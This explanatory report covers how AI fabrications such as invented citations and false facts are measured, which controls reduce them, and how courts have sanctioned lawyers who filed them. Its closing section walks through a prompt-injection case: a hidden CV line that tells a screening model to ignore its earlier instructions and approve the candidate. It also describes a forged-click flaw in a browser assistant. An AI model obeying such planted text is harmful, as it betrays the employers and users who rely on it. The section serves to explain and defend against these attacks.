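When there is no source to consult, or searching for every claim would be too slow, an evaluator can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but vary its answer when it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, a safeguard that abstains if two answers disagree.

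Comparing the exact wording doesn't work, because "10 March" and "March 10th" are the same answer. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in a 2024 *Nature* paper on a measure called semantic entropy. Their software collects several answers and uses a language model to group them by meaning, with two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In its simplest form, the measure is

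SE = − Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers with one meaning give 0. If four of the ten name one date, three another and three a third, the result is 1.09, and ten different dates give 2.30. A product can flag or withhold an answer when the value is too high.

In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state, so that one answer is enough. Kernel language entropy, another later method, makes the measure finer-grained by replacing the strict groups with degrees of similarity.

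Some evidence from citations suggests that agreement is a useful signal. Xu and colleagues repeated their requests for references and scored how stable the results were. The highest average score was 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invented ones, so some invented references also recurred. The references that recurred most were famous papers, which will have appeared many times in the training data.

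Agreement-based methods miss every error that a model makes consistently. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite a well-known machine-learning paper, AugMix, under a title it never had, probably because the "cite" button on a conference website supplies the wrong one. A model that learned this title from such papers might give it ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy would then be 0, the same as for a correct answer given every time. Common misconceptions have the same effect, and so does a document the model misreads the same way each time.

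The methods also raise false alarms, because a model's good answers can differ from one another, just as ten lawyers could name ten different but suitable precedents. For long answers, the software has to compare individual claims, since the full texts rarely agree in every detail. Each repeated question should go into a new conversation, because Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the same conversation.

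### Choosing a denominator

Once a checker has identified the wrong answers, evaluators have to turn them into a rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining does not change it. This amounts to a penalty of 1 point per mistake, so guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence. The firm released version 1.1 in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy.

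In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67. The difference of 12 points is the share of questions it answered wrongly. It declined or only partly answered the other 9%. But the page also reports a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.2, that gives 12/21, or about 57%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the exact value could lie anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

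| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12/100 | 12% |
| Questions answered either right or wrong | 12/91 | 13% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 12/21 | 57% |

All three figures describe the same answers. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs the 13%. The 57% is how often the model guesses when it lacks the right answer. Anyone who reads it as the share of answers that are false will overestimate that share more than fourfold.

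Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. This is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so its wrong answers make up less than 4% of all questions. Its net score is at most 64, the lowest score among the three settings of Fable 5.2 that take the top places. Gemini therefore answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and declined or only partly answered about a third or more. It makes far fewer mistakes than Fable 5.2 but also gives fewer right answers. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list at 8%.

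Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for a mistake. Fable 5.2 scores higher when the penalty is 1 point. At 9 points, the penalty for a 90% confidence threshold, the same answers from Fable 5.2 would score about −29, less than a program that always abstained would score.

The third denominator also complicates comparisons over time, because it shrinks as a model learns more. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that correct answers rose from 65.4% of questions for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, and the net score stayed level. Net scores have improved a great deal since November 2025, when the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

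The choice of questions also affects the rate. Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to fabricate when asked about obscure but real artworks and papers, and more likely to abstain when asked about invented ones. The researchers suspect that the training data contains just enough about an obscure work to make a guess worthwhile. A test with only fictitious items would therefore understate how often models fabricate. Leaked questions could also make models look more reliable than they are, but this seems unlikely on AA-Omniscience. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

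In professional work, even one wrong claim may be unacceptable. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark of 120 tasks, built with the company Harvey, that scores each finished document as a whole. A document that contains a material fabrication receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Benchmarks test models in isolation, so they don't measure how many fabrications people catch before publishing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the fabrications that remained by examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 onwards. The papers came from the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before or without journal review, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles.

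The researchers first searched for each title in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works, such as news articles, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search lowered it to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles and accepted a reference if they found a clear record of the work or consistent citations of it in several papers.

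Some references still matched nothing, and in papers from before ChatGPT these cannot be the work of a chatbot. They come from formatting problems and from works that the databases don't cover. The unmatched share stayed roughly constant until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as a baseline and attribute only the excess to language models. In simplified form:

fabricated references = N · (u − u₀)

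Here N is the number of references in a given period, u is the unmatched share in that period, and u₀ is the baseline.

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. From these rates, the researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across the four collections. The data ends in August, so the estimate depends on the trend having continued for the rest of the year.

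The method estimates how many references in a population are fabricated, but it can't show whether a particular reference is. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 references failed to match before 2023 and that 14 do now. About four of the 14 are probably fabricated. Zhao and colleagues therefore give each unmatched reference a probability of being fabricated, which here would be 4/14, or 29%, so an editor who rejected a paper because of one such reference would usually be wrong.

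The estimate assumes that ordinary matching failures stayed at their old level. If the databases have been slower to cover recent works, for example, part of the excess would not be fabrication. Several patterns suggest that language models account for much of it. Across subfields on arXiv, the excess was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship held for individual papers. The authors named in the unmatched references were also 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher's profile.

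The method undercounts for two other reasons. It checks only whether the title exists, so it misses real works that a paper misrepresents. It also counts a fabricated title as real once several papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no actual publication.

Fabrications usually make up a small part of a paper's reference list. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Most of these papers therefore look normal to a reviewer who checks a few references at random.

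Existing screening removed only a minority of fabricated references. arXiv moderators screen submissions, but auditing references isn't their job. Using data on 30,981 rejected manuscripts, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the fabrications remained in the published versions. The two percentages come from different sites, so multiplying them would not give the share that survives both steps. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, which helps explain the high survival rate.

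### Why the counts disagree

The main result of Xu and colleagues is that fabrication rates ranged from 14.23% (DeepSeek) to 94.93% (Hunyuan) across 13 models, which seems hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.39% on arXiv. They asked each model for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science and checked the references with CiteVerifier. Half of the 331,809 usable references were invalid. A manual check of 400 of the invalid ones confirmed 98% of them.

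The checker received these references directly from the model, before any author had screened them. An author might ask for twenty references, recognise six, look up four more and discard the rest, so the fabrication rate in published papers should be much lower. Xu and colleagues call their figures a controlled baseline for this reason. Asking for a bare list is also unusual, since authors normally want a reference for a specific argument.

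The range depends on which models and topics were tested. DeepSeek fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. The share of invalid references also varied by date, rising from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Part of that rise is unavoidable because a model without search has no information about papers published after its training. A study that asked mainly for classic papers in popular fields would find a much lower rate for the same models.

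Audits of published papers differ among themselves, largely because they count different things:

| Study | What the rate is a share of | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, model test | References that models wrote on request | No matching title | 14% to 95% |
| Fan and colleagues | Claims with a citation, or whole programming answers | Wrong reference or unsupported content; invented code elements | 30% to 85% |
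| Xu and colleagues, published papers | Papers at eight AI and security conferences, 2020 to 2025 | At least one invalid reference, confirmed by hand | 1.07% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers at three language-processing conferences, 2025 | At least one fabricated reference, confirmed by hand | 2.59% |
| Zhao and colleagues | References in four collections, August 2025 | Excess over the earlier unmatched share | 0.21% to 1.91% |

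A rate per paper is higher than a rate per reference. If each of a paper's 40 references had an independent 0.39% chance of being fabricated, about 14% of papers would contain at least one fabrication. Fabrications tend to cluster in the same papers, so the real share would be lower, but the rate per paper can still be many times the rate per reference.

The definitions also vary in strictness. Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or certain language-processing conferences, and they stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabrication. Their count is therefore a lower bound on the number of affected papers. Xu and colleagues included real works with badly wrong titles. About 0.9% of papers from 2020 to 2024 already had an invalid reference, so only the increase from that level to 1.61% in 2025 is new.

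The audits consistently show that the problem grew quickly. Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, and the steepest growth in the data of Zhao and colleagues began in mid-2024. The estimated levels differ more. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 invalid references, about 0.03% of those they examined, which is roughly an eighth of the 0.27% estimated for PubMed Central. Part of the gap arises because the lower figure is an average over six years, mostly before the increase. The rest could come from differences between fields, the conferences' reviewing, or the difference between confirming each case by hand and estimating an excess. Running both methods on the same papers would show how much the method contributes.

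## Which controls reduce fabrication, and by how much?

An operator can fetch documents before the model writes, let the model decline to answer, check the finished text, and have a person review it before anyone relies on it. All of these controls let some fabrications through, and most of them reduce the number of correct answers or take up someone's working time.

### Searching before writing

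Retrieval reduces fabrication because the model can read a fact in its input instead of recalling it from training data, where it may have appeared once or never. On the HALLUHARD benchmark, web search cut the fabrication rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%. The remaining rate is still far too high for a legal brief, and it implies that errors often arise after the search.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined fabrication in reference-list entries. BibTeX is a format with separate fields for author, title, year and so on, and a program can check most fields against publishers' records. The researchers chose 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were famous, some had hardly any citations, and some dated from 2025 or 2026, mostly after the models' training. The researchers gave GPT-5,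 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each paper and asked for the full entry, with each vendor's web search switched on.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. An average of about eight fields counted per entry, so if the errors had fallen at random, only about 23% of entries would have been fully correct. The errors must therefore cluster in particular entries.

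Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields and got another 3.5% partly right. A further 1.0% belonged to a different work or version, and 1.8% had no traceable source. Every request named a real paper that the models could look up, so the study measures how well they describe existing works rather than how often they invent one.

Search only partly made up for missing knowledge. The models got 92.7% of fields right for famous papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for recent ones, although they searched for more than 97% of the recent papers. Accuracy fell furthest for page numbers, from 93.2% for famous papers to 41.4% for recent ones. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and Gemini only 8, yet on recent papers Gemini got 83.4% of fields right and GPT-5 56.9%.

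Rao and Callison-Burch think that a model often finds the right paper and then writes the details from memory instead of copying them. That would explain the lower scores for recent work, but the vendors' search tools don't show where each detail came from. Search engines also take time to index new papers, which would lower the scores in the same way.

### Copying a record instead of writing one

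The researchers then tested a remedy, a small program called clibib. It takes an identifier such as a DOI (the permanent code publishers assign to an article) and fetches the record the publisher deposited, without using a model. The researchers connected clibib to the models in two ways.

In the single-stage version, the model could search the web and call clibib in one process. It searched, picked the best match, looked up that paper's identifier and wrote the entry, with up to three rounds of tool calls. Google's interface didn't allow this combination, so only GPT-5 and Claude were tested this way.

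The two-stage version began with the entry the model had already written using web search. The software fetched the record and checked that its title resembled the requested one. The model then received its entry and the record, with no tools. It was told to use the record's value for every field the record contained, keep its own values for the rest, and leave its entry unchanged if the titles showed that the record described another paper.

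This separate revision raised the share of correct fields from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It also did better than the single-stage version for both models that tried the two:

| Correct fields | Web search only | Lookup while writing | Separate revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
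| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

The two versions differed more in how many correct fields they spoiled. The single-stage version repaired 1,277 errors but spoiled 592 (4.8%) of the fields that had been correct, almost one new error for every two repairs. The separate revision spoiled only 0.8%, roughly one for every thirteen repairs. The gap remains when the comparison is limited to GPT-5 and Claude, the two models covered by the 4.8% figure. The 0.8% figure covers all three models, but the separate revision spoiled 1.0% of GPT-5's correct fields and 0.4% of Claude's.

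Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to workload. A model that has to search, choose a match, call a tool and write an entry can make a mistake at any step, while a model comparing two entries side by side has only one narrow task. The starting point probably matters too. The single-stage model wrote every entry from scratch, so a field that had been right the first time could come out wrong by chance. The revision step kept the existing entry unless the record contained a reason to change it.

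Some of the advantage may come from the experiment's design. From the researchers' description, the separate step appears to take the paper's web address or DOI from the benchmark's own data, whereas the single-stage model had to find it. If so, an operator whose users supply only a title would see a smaller gain. The result may also be circular, since the researchers used clibib to help build the answer key. To check this, they looked only at the three fields of research where they had consulted a second database. The gain there was larger, at 9.8 percentage points, which is reassuring, although the second database didn't cover every paper.

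Copying a citation from a database is more reliable than having a model write it, because the database returns the stored string, while the model generates a DOI or page range token by token and can produce a plausible but wrong digit. In an experiment by Szeider that Rao and Callison-Burch cite, exporting records directly from a computer science database gave 82.7% perfect entries, against 28.2% for a model with web search. The two studies used different papers, so the 82.7% and the 78.3% are only loosely comparable. Still, Szeider's result suggests that a product should let the model choose the record and have ordinary software insert it.

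The method works only if the right record exists and someone finds it. In the single-stage test, about 11% of lookups returned nothing, rising to nearly 15% for recent papers. The separate revision fully corrected 57.9% of entries with only one or two wrong fields, compared with 14.3% of the few entries that described the wrong paper. Even when an entry is fully correct, the paper may not support the sentence that cites it.

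### Training a model to say "I don't know"

When retrieval finds nothing useful, the model can still abstain. Frontier models kept guessing too often even when the question stated a penalty for wrong answers, so several groups have put the penalty into training.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small open models on questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers plus "I don't know". During training, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer cost 1 point, and abstaining earned r points, which the researchers varied. If the model's best answer has a probability q of being right, answering earns 2q − 1 points on average. It therefore pays to answer when

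q > (1 + r)/2

The table gives this break-even confidence for four values of r, followed by the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Points for abstaining (r) | Break-even confidence | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
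| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

Expected scores explain the results at both extremes. At r = −0.5, a blind guess among four options scores the same on average as abstaining, and neither model ever abstained. At r = 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. Before training it got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything would score slightly below zero, while abstaining on everything scores 0.3 points per question. Qwen started at 67.5%, which is worth 0.35 points per question, so answering still scored higher than abstaining, and the same reward can improve a model like this without stopping it from answering.

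For Qwen, training at r = 0.3 cut wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3% and right answers from 67.5% to 48.0%. The model lost about 20 right answers per hundred questions and avoided about 22 wrong ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the net score per hundred questions rises only from 35 to 38. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the score rises from −30 to +17.

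The test set had only about 100 questions, so each share of right answers has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The method also failed on open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite almost never answered "I don't know" to these problems, so training had no abstentions to reward, and Granite still never abstained afterwards. It did abstain when it was first shown examples with 30% of the correct answers replaced by "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 50% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 50% to 35%.

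### Choosing which answers to show

An operator who can't retrain the model can instead add a component that decides whether each answer reaches the user. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with further training of the model, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions without retrieval.

Their simple filter prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true. It converts how strongly the model favors "True" over "False" into a probability, which the researchers adjusted on 500 separate questions to match how often answers were right. The user sees the answer if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

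The learned selector works the same way, except that the scoring model has had extra training. The original model answered 2,000 questions four times each, and the researchers marked all 8,000 answers. A small add-on to the model then learned to predict the marks from the question and answer alone.

On 2,000 new questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector showed more answers than the simple filter (30.9% against 20.2%), and fewer of those answers were wrong (14.5% against 23.0%). The figures average two thresholds, 65% and 85%. Per hundred questions, they work out as follows:

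| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold, no filter | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Simple filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

The simple filter and the selector let through almost the same number of mistakes, but the selector kept about eleven more right answers. Most of these extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the simple filter released only two answers out of 2,000. Compared with the unfiltered model, the selector removed 30 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 19 right ones. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower for every method, because automatic marking rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

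The result did not carry over to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. The selector still had a lower error rate than the simple filter, but 43.0% of the answers it released were wrong. Under the scoring rule that matched the thresholds, it did worse than a program that declines every question. Terven and colleagues had adjusted the probabilities on TriviaQA but not on NQ-Open, so a stated probability of 85% no longer matched how often the event occurred. An operator who buys such a filter needs to adjust it on questions from the product's users.

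Training the model itself with four different reward schemes gave no clear improvement in this study, because the differences between the schemes varied too much from one training run to the next. The researchers note a possible obstacle, similar to the one in the mathematics experiment. The training method compares several responses to the same question. If they all attempt an answer, raising the penalty for answering lowers every score equally, so the model doesn't learn when to abstain.

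The selector also took less time to train. Its three training runs took 1.9 hours on one machine, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve runs that trained the model itself, although the two kinds of training used different amounts of data. In use, the selector adds a scoring step after every answer.

### Checking the finished text

A verifier checks claims after the model has written them. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and the verifier catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. It rejects 80 false claims and 45 true ones, leaving 20 false and 855 true. The share of false claims falls from 10% to 20/875, or about 2.3%.

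In general, if b is the share of false claims before the check, s the share of these that the verifier catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects, the share of false claims among those accepted is

b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The same verifier gives very different results for a better or worse writer:

| False claims per 1,000 | False share after the check | Share of rejected claims that were true |
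|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 36% |
| 300 | 8.3% | 13% |

Too many errors get past the verifier if the model writing the text is poor, but if that model is good, most of the verifier's objections are mistaken and people may stop reading them. Deleting rejected claims also removes true statements, and if the model rewrites the claims instead, the new text needs its own check.

The calculation assumes that the verifier catches 80% of this writer's errors. If both are language models trained on similar data, they may share some misconceptions. Suppose that 60 of the 100 false claims come from shared misconceptions and the verifier always accepts them, while it catches 80% of the other 40. Then 68 false claims survive, and they make up 7.4% of what the verifier accepts. An operator who measured the 80% on a different model's errors would underestimate how many false claims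 survive.

Shared errors also make a second verifier less effective. If its mistakes are independent of the first verifier's, it cuts the 20 remaining false claims to 4, or about 0.5% of the accepted claims. If it misses the same false claims as the first, all 20 remain, and because it also rejects another 43 true claims, the false share rises slightly, to 2.4%.

The BibTeX study gives an idea of how much errors can overlap. For GPT-5 and Claude, looking up references while writing got about 15% of fields wrong, and revising them in a separate step got about 10% wrong. If the errors were independent, both methods would fail on about 1.5% of fields. Both failed on 7.0%, almost five times as many. The methods used the same models and databases, and some papers were hard to find with either method.

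*Mata v. Avianca* is an extreme case of a shared error. When the court and the opposing side questioned the invented cases, the lawyers who had cited them submitted copies of the opinions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that ChatGPT had generated those too, with further false citations.

A verifier model may share the writer's misconceptions, so it needs evidence that the writer did not produce, such as the publisher's record or the text of a court judgment. Checking quotations without a model avoids this problem. Ordinary software can compare a quotation with the cited document character by character, though it will accept a falsehood that someone planted in the document.

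### Human review in the courts

Lawyers already have a duty to check what they file, so court decisions about invented citations show how human review fails in practice. We can't use these decisions to work out how often review succeeds because, as Vaquill points out, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, whichever tool supplied the text. Courts don't always punish everyone who fails in that duty. In a Delaware case, three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct with a brief that contained invented authorities. The magistrate judge imposed sanctions of $3,000 on two of them but spared the local counsel, who took responsibility for the errors despite having received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI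 Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

An AI policy does not guarantee that people check the output properly. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chair of its AI subcommittee still filed a brief with fabricated quotations attributed to real cases. After learning of the problem, the lawyer filed a corrected version without the quotation marks, but it still misdescribed the decisions. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

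Other corrections have failed too. In June 2026, Mike Masnick of the news site Techdirt reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them. According to Vaquill, the court called this a cover-up.

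Reviewers can also check the wrong things. One court's new rule, quoted by UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." That covers invented and misdescribed cases, but it would not obviously cover invented testimony. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony. A search of case law can't find that error, because the evidence is in the trial record.

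Some people who need to check their citations may not think they are using AI. In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor cited a precedent to the High Court that did not exist. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to the report quoted by guestposter in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A rule that applies only when a lawyer opens a chatbot would not cover a case like this.

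The penalties vary widely. Among the American decisions in Charlotin's database that involve a lawyer and a sum of money, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums mix fines with the other side's legal fees. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the filing. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and later ordered the lawyer responsible for the false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

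There is little sign that these penalties have reduced the number of cases. Charlotin's database had 149 entries in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The database's own page showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since then. The pace has stopped rising, but this could reflect how quickly Charlotin finds and adds decisions as much as how often courts issue them. AI use may also have grown while the number of errors stayed the same, in which case the error rate per AI-assisted filing has fallen.

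Charlotin's total includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involved people representing themselves, who often have no access to a legal database and no professional licence to lose. Vaquill counted 587 entries that involved lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction.

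Academic reviewers face the same task with less at stake. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) found 38 untraceable references in 13 of 353 published conference papers from 2025. Their program makes human checking practical by first searching databases, much as CiteVerifier does. A paper often has 30 to more than 100 references, and the program typically leaves 5 to 10 for a person to look up. A similar search for court decisions would have passed every case in the brief by the chair of the AI subcommittee, because those cases were real.

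## How do attackers manipulate a model through the text it reads?

In a prompt injection, an attacker writes part of the model's input to steer it, so the model may read the input accurately and still do the wrong thing. Reference checks, abstention and human review deal instead with mistakes that a model makes on its own.

David C gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. A system for recruiters uses a language model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview.

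### From the CV to the shortlist

Suppose the candidate types the line in white on a white page. A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV. The screening software extracts the characters and discards the colours, so the hidden line comes out like every other line. The software then sends this text and the employer's instruction to the model as a single prompt.

That prompt now contains two instructions, one from the employer and one from the candidate. If the candidate's line raises the probability of "approve" enough, the software picks that word, records it as the screening result and shortlists the candidate. The only access to the system the candidate needed was the ability to apply for a job.

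The text is white only because a recruiter might notice it otherwise. The same line in black would affect the model just as much. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) points out that website owners used this trick on search engines 25 years ago. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists "hire me" prompts in CVs among the injections that people have used in practice, though it classes them as low-impact or anecdotal.

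Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, describe the general form of the attack, in which the attacker adds text to the user's message or to material the system has fetched or stored, and looks for the wording most likely to produce the desired response. A job applicant may get only one attempt, but somebody attacking a popular assistant can open an account and test many versions before sending one to a victim.

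### The cure that databases have

Many security engineers compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs use SQL, a language, to send commands to a database. Some carelessly written websites insert a visitor's input directly into a command. A visitor who types SQL into a name field can then change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

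The cure is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the visitor's input will go:

SELECT score FROM candidates WHERE name = ?

This sets what the database will do. The program supplies the name separately, and the database only compares it with the names in the table. If a visitor types SQL commands into the field, the database looks for a candidate with that text as a name and finds none. The defence works without anyone having to recognise the attack.

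A developer can write a prompt with a similar slot for the CV and mark where the CV starts and ends. But the model still receives the marks and the CV as one sequence, and David C writes that a model only ever predicts the next token, with no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Marking the CV can make an injection less likely to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the CV only as data.

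A database can compare a name without acting on its meaning, but a screening model's answer has to depend on the content of the CV. "Managed a team of twelve" should raise the score. The employer wants some sentences in the CV to affect the decision and others not to, and a placeholder can't express that distinction.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless puts prompt injection in the same category as SQL injection. The comparison fairly describes the cause, since in both cases a system treats data as an instruction. David C objects to it because engineers who know SQL injection may expect a remedy equivalent to the parameterised query, and there may never be one. SQL injection peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build models into most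 of their software without planning for prompt injection.

### The confusable deputy

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, an older term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. A human equivalent would be a clerk with a key to the archive who fetches a file for a stranger because the request form looked right.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, runs one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks. The security firm Manifold Security found that the assistant never checked whether the click was real (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Any other browser extension the user had installed could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, without having to persuade the model of anything.

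The usual remedy for a flaw like this is to verify that the click came from a person. A prompt injection involves no click to verify. The attacker's request is part of the text the model has to read anyway, so David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, operators should try to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and avoid using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

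### Could training create a boundary?

Some researchers still hope to teach models the missing distinction. Damianakis and Psounis list several training methods for this, including OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy, StruQ and SecAlign. The idea is to rank each source of text. In Damianakis and Psounis's summary of vendors' documents, the model maker's rules rank highest, followed by the platform's and the operator's instructions and then the user's message. Web pages, uploaded files and tool output have no authority. Lower-ranked text should not override higher-ranked text, however official it sounds.

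This is reasonable, because models learned to follow instructions from examples and can presumably learn from examples when not to. A screening model that ignores nearly every planted instruction would be good enough for many employers, who already tolerate exaggerated CVs.

Changing the model's architecture might achieve more. Some ARM processors tag each area of memory with its purpose and enforce the separation in hardware. Similarly, each token given to a language model could come with a label showing its source. If the labels were kept separate from the text, a candidate could not forge them. But the network would still have to learn how to treat text labelled "CV", and the CV would still have to influence the score.

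Sceptics doubt that prompt injection can be solved because there are so many possible attacks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but training can cover only a tiny sample of the rest, and an attacker needs just one that works. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on."

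David C makes the more cautious claim that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, which seems about right. Next-token prediction explains why a model offers no guarantee, but only tests can show how rare training can make the failures.

### Who attacks whom

In a direct injection, the user types the malicious text. In an indirect injection, a third party puts it in material the system reads later. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break the rules its maker trained into it.

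| Attack | Who writes the text | Whose instructions it overrides | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | The user | The operator's | The operator |
| Indirect injection | A third party | The operator's or the user's | The user, the operator, or people whose data the system holds |
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | The model maker's | People whom the output helps to harm, sometimes the user |

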